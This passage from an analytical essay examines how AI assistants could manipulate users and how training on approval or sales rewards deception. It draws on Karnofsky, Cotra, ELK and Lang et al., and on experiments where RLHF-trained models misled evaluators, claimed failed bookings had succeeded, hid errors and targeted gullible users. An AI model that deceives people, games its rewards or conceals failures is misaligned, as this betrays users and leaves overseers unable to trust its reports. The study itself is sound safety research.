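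The choice of information is a problem even when the order doesn't matter. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take a job, and they have time to discuss only five of thirty relevant facts. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and some would make the job sound wonderful while others would make it sound dreadful. An assistant that wanted the user to accept could choose a favourable set without saying anything false. If it then described the user's decision as an informed wish, it would be treating the result of its own influence as evidence of what the user really wanted.

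Railton noticed a milder version of this problem. Giving people information that would clarify their interests may also change their psychology, and so alter what one is trying to measure, much as asking people about their preferences can affect the preferences they express. He took this as a reason to be cautious rather than to abandon the idea.

Carlsmith considers a test, though not a reliable one, for separating insight from what he calls mind-hacking. If an orator could have convinced someone of anything, that counts against the legitimacy of what the person now believes. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that mind-hacking. A dangerous message might also work only because of its particular content, and so pass the test.

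A more practical reply is for the assistant to choose facts by a rule that favours neither conclusion. It could mention the facts most likely to change the user's decision in either direction, then let the user decide what else to ask about. An inspector could check whether the assistant would have mentioned the same kind of fact if that fact had counted against the job. The assistant would still have to choose how to word each fact, but it would have much less freedom to lead the user to a conclusion it had already chosen.

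Acting on people's informed wishes can still mean overriding what they say. Yudkowsky thought that friends should not normally extrapolate each other's wishes beyond the point where the other would readily agree. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought, the friend's answer should stand, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their supposed good. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

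Yet Yudkowsky would not apply the rule for friends to a sufficiently powerful system. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that a wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to be quiet, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky denies that this genie would be helping Fred. The rule would protect Fred from an overconfident adviser but not from his own disastrous instructions, and a powerful system could make either mistake worse.

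A system acting on people's informed wishes would have to judge how much each person values making their own decisions, and it could be wrong. This risk remains even if most people's informed wishes include a wish to decide for themselves, so that the system would rarely overrule anyone. A firmer rule would allow the system to use informed wishes as a reason to speak up or decline to help, but never as a reason to act secretly against an instruction. The drawback is that the system would sometimes stand by while people made serious mistakes.

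Carlsmith's view gives some support to the firmer rule. One of his friends was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because he would still have to decide how to respond to a fact about what he would want under other conditions. If Carlsmith is right, people would still need to make their own choices in the present, even if their informed wishes could be predicted perfectly.

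### The circle between manipulation and reflection

These difficulties also affect the definition of manipulation. Tarsney's definition depends on what people would choose under "semi-ideal" conditions, and other definitions appeal to what people would accept after careful thought. But careful thought is a good guide only if nobody has corrupted it. If sound reflection is then defined as free of manipulation, the two definitions are circular.

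A chatbot might spend months persuading a lonely man to consult it about every decision. He might then look back over their conversations, reflect at length and approve of everything it did. His approval shows that the chatbot did not manipulate him only if it has not corrupted his judgement. Applying the definitions to his case therefore requires an independent way to tell whether it has.

Carlsmith finds a similar circularity in theories of idealised values. Someone who asks which kind of idealisation to trust might be told to trust the kind they would choose if they were idealised. He compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that would win under the best voting procedure. It is also not enough that people approve of the process afterwards, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing.

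An observer can avoid deciding what ideal reflection would be like by asking whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. If the chatbot told the man that it was trying to make him rely on it, he might well stop talking to it. But nagging still works when people know about it, and the wording of a choice may influence people who have been warned about such effects. Failing this disclosure test is therefore better evidence of manipulation than passing it is of honesty.

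When people consent to an influence in advance, they make the decision before it can affect their judgement. A smoker might ask a health assistant to send him frightening pictures whenever he buys cigarettes, knowing that they will work partly by disgust. He must still understand what he is agreeing to, so someone has to choose what to tell him, though this is a smaller problem than the original one. Advance consent also gives priority to a person's earlier views, which may have been wrong. And a student can't give detailed approval in advance to every idea that will change her mind at university.

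A system could also interfere as little as possible with a person's reflection. It would answer questions and correct factual errors without trying to move anyone's values in a particular direction. Farquhar and colleagues similarly treat political beliefs as something a system should have no incentive to control. The system's answers, and its refusals to answer, would still affect what people valued. But developers may be able to remove a reason to steer people even if they cannot remove every effect on them.

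The circularity matters less for factual questions. If an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, we can see the mistake without a theory of ideal reflection. People can also check whether a television breaks down or whether a seller has another offer. Disagreements about how to live can't be checked as independently, so a system trying to act on people's informed wishes has more reason to be cautious about changing their values than about correcting their factual mistakes.

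### Manipulation is about means, informed wishes about ends

Karnofsky contrasts systems that differ both in how they influence people and in what they are trying to achieve. Separating these two differences gives four possibilities.

| | Aims at what people would want if informed | Aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Never manipulates people** | A health assistant tells a smoker the truth about his risks and helps him give up if he chooses. | A system aims to have as many prime numbers as possible written down. It openly says so and does honest translation work in return for computing time. |
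| **Manipulates people when useful** | A health assistant invents a frightening test result so that a smoker gives up, which he would want to do if he understood his risks. | The system that collects prime numbers hides its aim and flatters its supervisors so that they give it more computers. |

Karnofsky thinks training will tend to produce something like the system that flatters its supervisors rather than the honest health assistant. The other two systems fit neither side of this contrast, so his prediction depends on both his claim about reward and his claim about aims.

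The health assistant that invents a test result to get the smoker to quit is a benevolent manipulator. The case is awkward because he might be furious if he found out. If his informed wishes include not being deceived, the assistant has violated that wish to serve his wish to quit. It clearly acts on his informed wishes only if he would approve of the deception as well as the quitting, as a smoker might if he had begged his friends to stop him by any means.

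The honest collector of prime numbers is also possible, but it has to stay honest even when telling the truth may lead supervisors who dislike prime numbers to change its aim or switch it off. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system with strange motives could be safe if it reliably rejected certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power. He thinks the motives that matter most for this are "applied centrally to actions rather than long-term outcomes". He acknowledges a standard worry that a system with long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful strategy that its restrictions failed to rule out.

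### Demanding and modest targets

Developers could aim for a system that acts on everyone's informed wishes. This is a demanding target, because the system would have to predict those wishes, deal with people whose wishes depend on the order in which they learn things, and decide what to do when people disagree. Yudkowsky's proposal was an attempt at this. A more modest target would be a system that avoids doing things people would object to as soon as someone told them clearly what was happening.

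Carlsmith similarly distinguishes "sovereign AI" from systems that follow instructions safely. Sovereign AI, a term he takes from Yudkowsky, has values so good that people could safely let it shape the future without being able to correct it. He thinks developers should aim for the instruction-following kind, partly because it leaves more room for error in a system's motives. This goal is close to the modest target, but it differs because a user may give instructions that other people would plainly object to, so developers would need to decide whose objections count.

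Karnofsky generally uses "AI alignment" to mean building very powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilisation, which he says does not require perfect agreement with human values. A system that only worked on cures for cancer, or only put two identical strawberries on a plate, would count as a success if it posed no danger to humanity's existence. A travel assistant that kept booking flights to the wrong Birmingham would also meet this modest standard, although it would not be a refraining system.

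The modest target also avoids some of the difficulties described above. People whose values would diverge after years of study can agree today that they don't want an AI system to seize power or secretly empty their bank accounts. Most would also object at once if they learned that a system was manipulating them, so a system would have to avoid most manipulation to meet the target. But people sometimes object because they are mistaken. A patient might refuse a safe treatment after reading a false rumour, and a system that respected the refusal might leave the patient worse off.

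Karnofsky does not think even the modest target would be easy to reach by trial and error. In his view, training a system not to gain too much power has the same basic problem as training it to be honest. People can penalise only the power grabs they notice and can stop.

### An adviser and a mistaken client

Suppose an AI adviser manages investments for Maria, who has £40,000 saved towards a house she hopes to buy next year. She asks it to put the money in a fund that she wrongly believes carries a government guarantee. The adviser estimates a 90% chance that the fund will be worth £44,000 after a year and a 10% chance that it will be worth £24,000. A government-guaranteed savings account would give her £41,200.

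The adviser could buy the fund without comment. That would follow her instruction but ignore the false belief behind it, much as handing over box A would ignore Fred's reason for choosing it. She would have a 90% chance of being pleased with the result. If developers judged the adviser only by asking her a year later how the investment had gone, they would usually miss what the adviser had failed to tell her.

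The AI could secretly put the money in the savings account while letting her think she owned the fund, or scare her away from the fund with a rumour that it was about to collapse. Either would make it a benevolent manipulator at best. It might also be wrong about her wishes, because the fund's average value after a year is £42,000, £800 more than the savings account would pay, and some well-informed people would accept the risk.

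An adviser that refrains from manipulation would tell her that the fund has no guarantee and show her the relevant passage in its documents. It would also give her both possible results with their probabilities and ask how a loss would affect her plans. If she then says she can't afford to lose £16,000 and chooses the savings account, the adviser has learned what she wants once she understands a little more. If she says she could wait a few more years for a house and still wants the fund, the adviser accepts her decision, even though it might have chosen differently in her place.

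Maria might instead refuse to believe the adviser because her brother-in-law assured her that the fund was guaranteed. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls Fred's volition on the matter muddled. The adviser has options that don't require deceiving Maria. It could suggest that she phone the fund's managers or invest a smaller amount while she checks. It could also openly decline to place the order, which would leave her free to place it elsewhere.

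The hardest case is when the adviser can predict that Maria will choose the fund if she hears about the likely gain first, and the savings account if she hears about the possible loss first. She would know the same facts either way, so we can't use them to tell which choice is her informed wish. The adviser could pick the order that leads to the result it prefers without saying anything false. Or it could tell her that the order seems to be affecting her answer, show her the two results side by side, and let her take a few days to decide.

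## Why rewarding results can reward manipulation

An adviser that warns Maria about the missing guarantee may get a lower rating than one that buys the fund without mentioning it. If so, training on her ratings would discourage the warning. A system can also earn reward by manipulating people who don't score it. For example, a shop's AI sales assistant that gets a point for every sale can earn points by misleading customers. More accurate judges would help with Maria's adviser, which benefits from staying quiet only because she misjudges the service she received. They wouldn't necessarily help with the sales assistant, because misleading customers earns it points even when the sales are counted correctly.

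### The argument from judges' mistakes

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares two rules that a system might learn for answering questions. One is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully. The other is to say whatever it predicts the judge will think is correct. Both rules produce true answers and score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong. Karnofsky concludes that, in the long run, training favours pleasing the judge, even if the judge rarely makes mistakes.

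His conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Judges err in predictable ways.
2. The system can tell when a judge is likely to err.
3. The system's attempts include answers that exploit the error.
4. Training strengthens a general rule for pleasing the judge, not just isolated habits.
5. Nothing in the reward offsets the gain.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and earns one point for each answer the judge accepts. The judge is wrong about 50 of the questions. The system earns 950 points if it answers honestly and 1,000 if it tells the judge what he already believes.

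The developers then bring in a panel to recheck a random tenth of the answers. The panel would catch 40 of the judge's 50 errors if it rechecked every answer, and would make the same mistake as he did on the other 10. Because it rechecks only a tenth, it catches 4 on average. If the judge wrongly rejected an honest answer, the panel gives the answer its point. If he accepted a false one, the panel replaces its point with a reward of minus 20.

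| Strategy | Points from the judge | Average effect of the panel | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 950 | 4 honest answers gain a point each: +4 | 954 |
| Always pleases the judge | 1,000 | 4 false answers drop from 1 to −20: −84 | 916 |
| Pleases him only on the 10 questions where the panel errs too | 960 | 4 honest answers gain a point each: +4 | 964 |

The panel's penalty makes indiscriminate flattery a losing strategy, as would any penalty above 10.5 points. But the selective strategy still beats honesty by 10 points, and would at any penalty, because the panel doesn't catch the errors in those 10 answers and so never penalizes them. Even if the panel rechecked every answer, honesty would earn 990 points and the selective strategy 1,000.

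A severe penalty can make matters worse. The table assumes that the panel penalises only answers that are false. If the panel also deducts 20 points for each honest answer it mistakenly thinks is false, which happens once on average, the honest strategy's total falls to 934 and the selective strategy now leads by 30 points. A heavier penalty would widen the gap. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines the Catholic Church training a system in the 1400s. If the system discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score higher by lying about it, and strict examiners would strengthen that incentive.

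### Which mistakes a system can exploit

Suppose the judge knows all the right answers but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, at random. An honest system still earns about 950 points, but now no other strategy earns more. On any yes-or-no question, an honest answer has a 95% chance of earning a point and a false one has a 5% chance. The same is true if the judge's errors follow a pattern that the system can't detect. Without a panel, a false answer to a yes-or-no question earns more on average than an honest one only if the judge is more than 50% likely to be wrong about that particular question.

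A few judges are enough to remove most random errors. If three judges each err independently on 5% of questions, a majority vote is wrong on only about 0.7%. But voting doesn't help when all three believe the same myth, because they all make the same mistake.

Cotra gives several reasons to expect judges to make the same mistakes. People like quick fixes such as diet pills, spend too little on preventing rare disasters, and are slow to act on harms that affect many people slightly, such as air pollution. A system that manages a supply chain could therefore raise its score by improving daily efficiency while leaving the company more exposed to a rare but very expensive shortage. Judges chosen by the same company may well also share political and ideological biases, which are another source of error.

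### When judges see only part of what happens

Even a judge without vanity or prejudice can make predictable mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who reasons sensibly but sees only part of what a system does. The system sees the full state of its surroundings, while the judge sees observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. He then compares attempts by how good he expects them to be, given that belief.

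Let s be everything that happens in one attempt, G(s) its true value and O(s) what the judge sees. B is the judge's belief, which gives a probability to each sequence of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. Training on the judge's comparisons then rewards the apparent value

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}[\,G(s')\,]$$

The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short. Write J(π) for the average true value that a policy π achieves, J_obs(π) for its average apparent value, and put a bar over each error to show its average under that policy. It follows that

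$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification.** The policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

Their theorem compares a policy with the highest apparent value to one with the highest true value, where neither is best by both measures. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so by the equation its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger, which means the judge overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

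One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The following numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, because the user won't know to fix it. Doing nothing is worth 0. The installation works half the time. If the log is empty, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, so he values an empty log at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

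Trying openly has an average true value of 1, the highest available, and the judge values it correctly. Trying with the messages suppressed has a true value of 0, but the judge values it at 1.5, so training on his comparisons would favour hiding the errors. A more suspicious judge would avoid this. If he thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time, he would value a silent log below −4 and prefer to see the error message.

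A judge who is too suspicious causes overjustification instead. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the assistant can choose to print a long record that the user would rather not read. If the judge assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, training favours printing the record. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

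The theorem therefore does not show that judging from partial observations always rewards manipulation. Overjustification wastes the judge's time but gives him true information. Deceptive inflation is closer to manipulation, although it is defined only in terms of averages and doesn't require the system to intend anything. The theorem also doesn't apply when the same policy is best by both standards.

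The analysis also assumes that the judge chooses between attempts with a probability that depends on the difference in their apparent values, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that it finds the best policy for the reward it learns. Lang and colleagues accept that their model of the judge is unrealistic, but they consider it optimistic because real people are less consistent. They also assume that the judge doesn't know the system's policy. A perfect reasoner who knew it exactly would make no error on average, because he would know how often a log with no error messages hid a failure. They leave out systems that describe their own results to the judge, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports growth.

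Accounting for what the judge can and cannot see in training only partly solves the problem. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so we can't infer from the judge's choices how he would value each case separately. A reward that greatly overvalued success with the messages suppressed could fit every choice he made and still encourage the assistant to hide errors.

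### Whether the system can tell, and whether it tries

Cotra expects a very capable system to know its judges well. People's ratings of its work would reveal a lot about what they look for and their biases. It could also read detailed descriptions of machine learning and of its own training, and its developers would probably teach it that it is a model in training. She compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

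Training may not need anything so sophisticated. If Karnofsky always marks down criticism of his own articles, a system could learn to agree with those articles without representing his pride or even his existence. It would only need to respond to some feature of the question that correlates with his mistakes. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the result is less like manipulating people as needed, because a system with this habit might go on defending the articles to someone who disliked them.

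The panel's mistakes are harder to predict than the judge's. Suppose the system can predict which 50 questions the judge gets wrong but not which 10 of them will also fool the panel. A false answer to one of the 50 then has an 8% chance of losing 20 points, so its expected reward is −0.68, compared with 0.08 for an honest answer. The system does better to answer all 50 honestly, and the audit works until the system can predict which mistakes the panel shares. In 1,000 questions, the panel rechecks only about five answers on which the judge is wrong, and it shares his mistake on only one of those. The system would therefore learn to predict the shared mistakes slowly from rewards alone, though it might infer them from what it has learned about people.

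A system also has to produce an exploitative answer before training can strengthen it. It is likely to produce false answers that repeat a popular belief, because that belief appears many times in the text it first learned from. Elaborate schemes can be much rarer. If a system tries a scheme on average once in a million attempts, there is about a 95% chance that it won't try it at all in 50,000.

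Small steps can make up for some of this. A slightly warmer tone may earn a slightly better rating, and so may an answer that appears to have taken more effort. Cotra compares such tactics to a barista turning up the charm to get better tips. Each step makes the next one more likely. A system that can plan might also reason its way to a scheme that random variation would almost never produce. Karnofsky largely assumes this ability when he supposes that systems do whatever it takes to perform well, so the premise is more secure for the very capable systems he has in mind than for weaker ones.

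### General rules and isolated habits

A system could earn all 1,000 points without learning any rule about judges. If the same questions were repeated, it could memorise 50 false answers. It would then be wrong about 50 things but have no tendency to deceive a new judge about something else.

Varied training makes memorising less practical. Cotra argues that a network trained to predict many kinds of writing can't memorise it all, and simple statistics are not accurate enough, so training pushes it towards deeper principles. By the same reasoning, a system that faces new questions and new judges would do better with a general way of predicting approval. But it might learn a rule that is more general than memorised answers and simpler than a model of the judge, such as agreeing with any opinion the user has expressed or repeating conventional views. Such rules would win some of the 50 extra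 points, and training might not take the system beyond them.

Training is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three parts, which come from limits on what the network can represent, limited training data, and an imperfect search for good parameters. The network reaches the best possible policy only if all three are zero, and in practice none is. Honest answers also earn 950 of the 1,000 points. Those rewards might firmly establish a habit of reporting what the network's information indicates before the network has learned enough about judges to do anything else.

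This is a good reason not to assume that training produces manipulation just because it favours it. It is a weaker reason to expect honesty, because the same imperfections could produce many other behaviours. Cotra grants that training may fall short of the maximum in strange ways, but doubts that they will be the ones "most convenient to us". She also points out that honesty can at best tie with judge-pleasing. If the judge made no mistakes, both would earn 1,000 points.

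If honesty and manipulation earn the same reward, or nearly the same, training might favor whichever is simpler. Perhaps "tell the truth" is a simpler rule than "predict what this person believes and say that". Karnofsky replies that truth-telling is not very simple when questions are open-ended and depend on values, and that acting on people's informed wishes could easily be more complicated than doing whatever they reward. He also argues that a capable enough system would learn a complicated rule if it earned more, just as people who depend on a supervisor's rating usually work out how the supervisor judges them.

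The first reply seems stronger for questions about how to live than for questions about whether a television breaks down. The second depends on how much more the complicated rule earns. Suppose training minimises the average reward missed plus a penalty λC, where C measures a rule's complexity and λ is the weight given to it. If the judge errs on a fraction ε of questions, honesty wins when

$$\lambda\,(C_{\text{pleasing}} - C_{\text{honest}}) > \varepsilon$$

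In the 1,000-question example, ε is 0.05, so honesty's advantage in simplicity has to be worth more than 0.05 points per question. If the judge erred once in a million questions, a tiny advantage would be enough. But if pleasing the judge is the simpler rule, the left side is negative and training favors that rule even when the judge is never wrong. Developers don't have such a formula for everything that influences a real network, so they can't calculate which rule training will favor.

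### The direct translator and the human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) compare these rules in a more precise setting. They ask how developers could get a network to report information that it has but does not show in its ordinary output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Part of its AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions. The system then chooses actions that lead to a video people would like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Since the predictor can forecast what the camera will show after the tampering, it must in some sense contain the information that tampering will occur.

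The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the correct answers for training in cases simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

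| What happens | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |
| It stays, but a shadow hides it from the camera | It is gone | It is there | It is gone |

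If the training examples include only cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters score the same. If people mislabel some cases, such as the one with the shadow, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. Either way, developers could not tell from a perfect training score that they had an honest reporter.

The human simulator just predicts human opinion, and it doesn't need an aim or a plan to deceive anyone. But if the SmartVault chooses actions partly by how reassuring the reporter's answers are, it could select a sequence that removes the diamond and fools the camera, because the reporter would say that all was well. The diamond's owners would be deceived, even though neither the predictor nor the reporter was built to deceive them.

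Christiano and colleagues considered a penalty for complexity, but it might not favor the direct translator over the simulator. The translator initially looks simpler because it needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret what they see. With a large enough predictor, however, translating could become more complicated than simulating a person, because the simulator's complexity depends on the person and not on the predictor. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for example, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The predictor may also already contain a model of people, which the simulator could reuse.

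This argument shows that good performance on questions people can check is compatible with either reporter, not that the human simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they counted any plausible counterexample against a proposal. They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They also admitted that their example of a predictor with more and more layers of physics was not particularly realistic.

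They also thought that a training method that favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect would still favour it if the judges made few enough mistakes. For example, if the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. But in the hardest cases, the honest reporter might need far more examples. If it needed a billion, they suggest, people might have to get the error rate down to about one in a billion.

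It can also be difficult to tell a human simulator from a direct translator by examining its internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to expose a human simulator by adding tasks that involve predicting people's behaviour. A simulator with scrambled workings could do badly at those tasks, so a poor result would not show that developers had found a direct translator.

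### Tests without a human judge

The argument from judges' mistakes applies much less to training that uses automatic tests, because these tests have no pride, politics or tiredness to exploit.

A test can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose developers ask for a program that sorts any list and test it on 20 lists. A system could pass by writing a program that only recognises those 20 lists and prints the right results. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Reward hacking doesn't necessarily manipulate anyone, but it becomes deceptive if the system also tells a user that the program works on every list and the user relies on that.

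Unlike a test with a definite answer, a reward model predicts people's ratings. Karnofsky thinks the basic problem would be the same if developers used a model of his judgements. The model would learn his predictable mistakes. It would also make mistakes of its own, and an AI that exploited those might give answers that no person would find persuasive.

Some automatic measures depend on people's choices. A computer can record without error whether a customer bought a television, but the customer had to decide to buy it.

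### Manipulating people who stand between the system and the result

Suppose an AI sales assistant talks to 1,000 customers about a television that often fails within a year. If it mentions the failures, 200 people buy the television. If it leaves them out, 260 do. The assistant gets one point per sale, so the misleading description earns it 60 more points, even if every sale is counted correctly.

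This argument therefore holds only if other people affect the result and manipulation influences them more successfully than the honest methods the system might use. It doesn't depend on judges making mistakes, or on the system being able to tell when they do. The remaining requirements are much the same. The system must try the manipulative method, training must strengthen something more general than one sales pitch, and any drop in reward must be too small to cancel the gain.

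Honesty sometimes sells more, because a customer who trusts the assistant might come back for a washing machine and recommend the shop to friends. If the reward counted sales over ten years, honesty about the television could earn more reward than the extra 60 sales. A reward given on the day of the sale leaves out both the returning customers and the broken televisions.

Complaints can also change the result. Suppose the assistant loses three points for each complaint, one for the cancelled sale and two as a penalty. If 10 of the 260 buyers complain, the misleading description still earns 230 points, compared with 200 for the honest one. The honest description would score higher only if more than 20 buyers complained. Many buyers might never find out that the assistant had left anything out, and those who did might complain too late to affect its training.

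In Karnofsky's example, an assistant misleads a seller to get a cheap television. His main concern is manipulation that the company does not notice, because it continues to earn reward. But manipulation might not earn the most reward. A truthful threat to buy elsewhere might get a lower price than a lie, especially if the seller could check the assistant's claims. Training on the price alone would then strengthen the honest tactic, but only because it got a lower price.

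A company has an obvious reason to correct an AI system that gives it false answers, but a shop whose AI assistant misleads customers may profit, at least until the customers or a regulator find out. Karnofsky imagines companies competing to build AI systems that run ever more successful snack businesses, with more addictive snacks and better marketing. The companies might not see some of the resulting influence as a fault, although many of their customers would object if they understood it.

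Developers who do object can reward individual steps or forbid misleading messages. But if reviewers catch crude lies and miss careful omissions, the system loses points for the lies and still earns them for sales it makes through omissions. It would then exploit the reviewers' mistakes as well as the customers', just as the selective strategy exploited the 10 questions the panel got wrong.

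## What experiments have found when approval or results are rewarded

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which one came closer to the goal. A reward model learned from these choices, and about 900 of them were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI reported that a robot trained to grasp objects had learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

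The robot's training started from random movements, and movements that looked like grasping scored well, so it didn't need any concept of a camera or a viewer. Researchers have since looked for similar effects in language models, which can mislead people with words.

### Training on judges' approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using two tasks. In one, the model Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

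For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they gave a reward for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, out of 34 on average, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests of their own.

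Human evaluators then judged outputs from the models before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced each one. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, ChatbotArena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
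| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real performance barely improved. After a model was trained with the specialised reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the mistakes weren't simply due to less effort.

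The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of that set, but it was clear enough for evaluators to find the error easily.

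For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the outputs misleading.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported faults that seriously weaken the question-answering result. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the opening of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the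 model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of earning reward by finding the right answer, but it could still earn reward by arguing persuasively.

They then repeated the ChatbotArena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on both the missing text and other details of the set-up.

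This re-test covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue more convincingly in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. Testing this would require another study with people.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates judges who have no time to check it. The second argument is reasonable for hurried judges in general, but the evaluators in their study had the passage, though only for three minutes. The reward models were therefore given less information than the people they stood in for.

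The programming result is more reliable. The training software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward here came from automatic tests. The model learned to exploit gaps in two easy tests, which also got its programs past people who tested them in much the same way.

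### Training on users' ratings

A model in training usually knows nothing about the hired judge who will score its answer, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether a chatbot would learn to use this against them. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and trained it in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in four kinds of conversation:

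- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, which users could not see, and they tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as though nothing had happened.
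- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The booking conversations are the clearest case of manipulation, because the chatbot earned approval by giving users a false belief, while agreeing with someone's politics is closer to flattery. The conversations closely resemble Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides its error messages.

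Harmful answers became common within a few rounds of this training, although the method relied on random variation to find them. The model had behaved well almost everywhere beforehand, so one might have expected it to try such answers too rarely for the reward to strengthen them. Harmful answers also became common in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The exploitable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without that hint.

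This is the closest match in these experiments to Karnofsky's idea of a system that manipulates people as needed. The ratings guaranteed that treating the two groups differently would earn the most reward, so it isn't surprising that this strategy succeeded. It is more surprising that such a simple training method found the strategy when it was rewarded in so few conversations.

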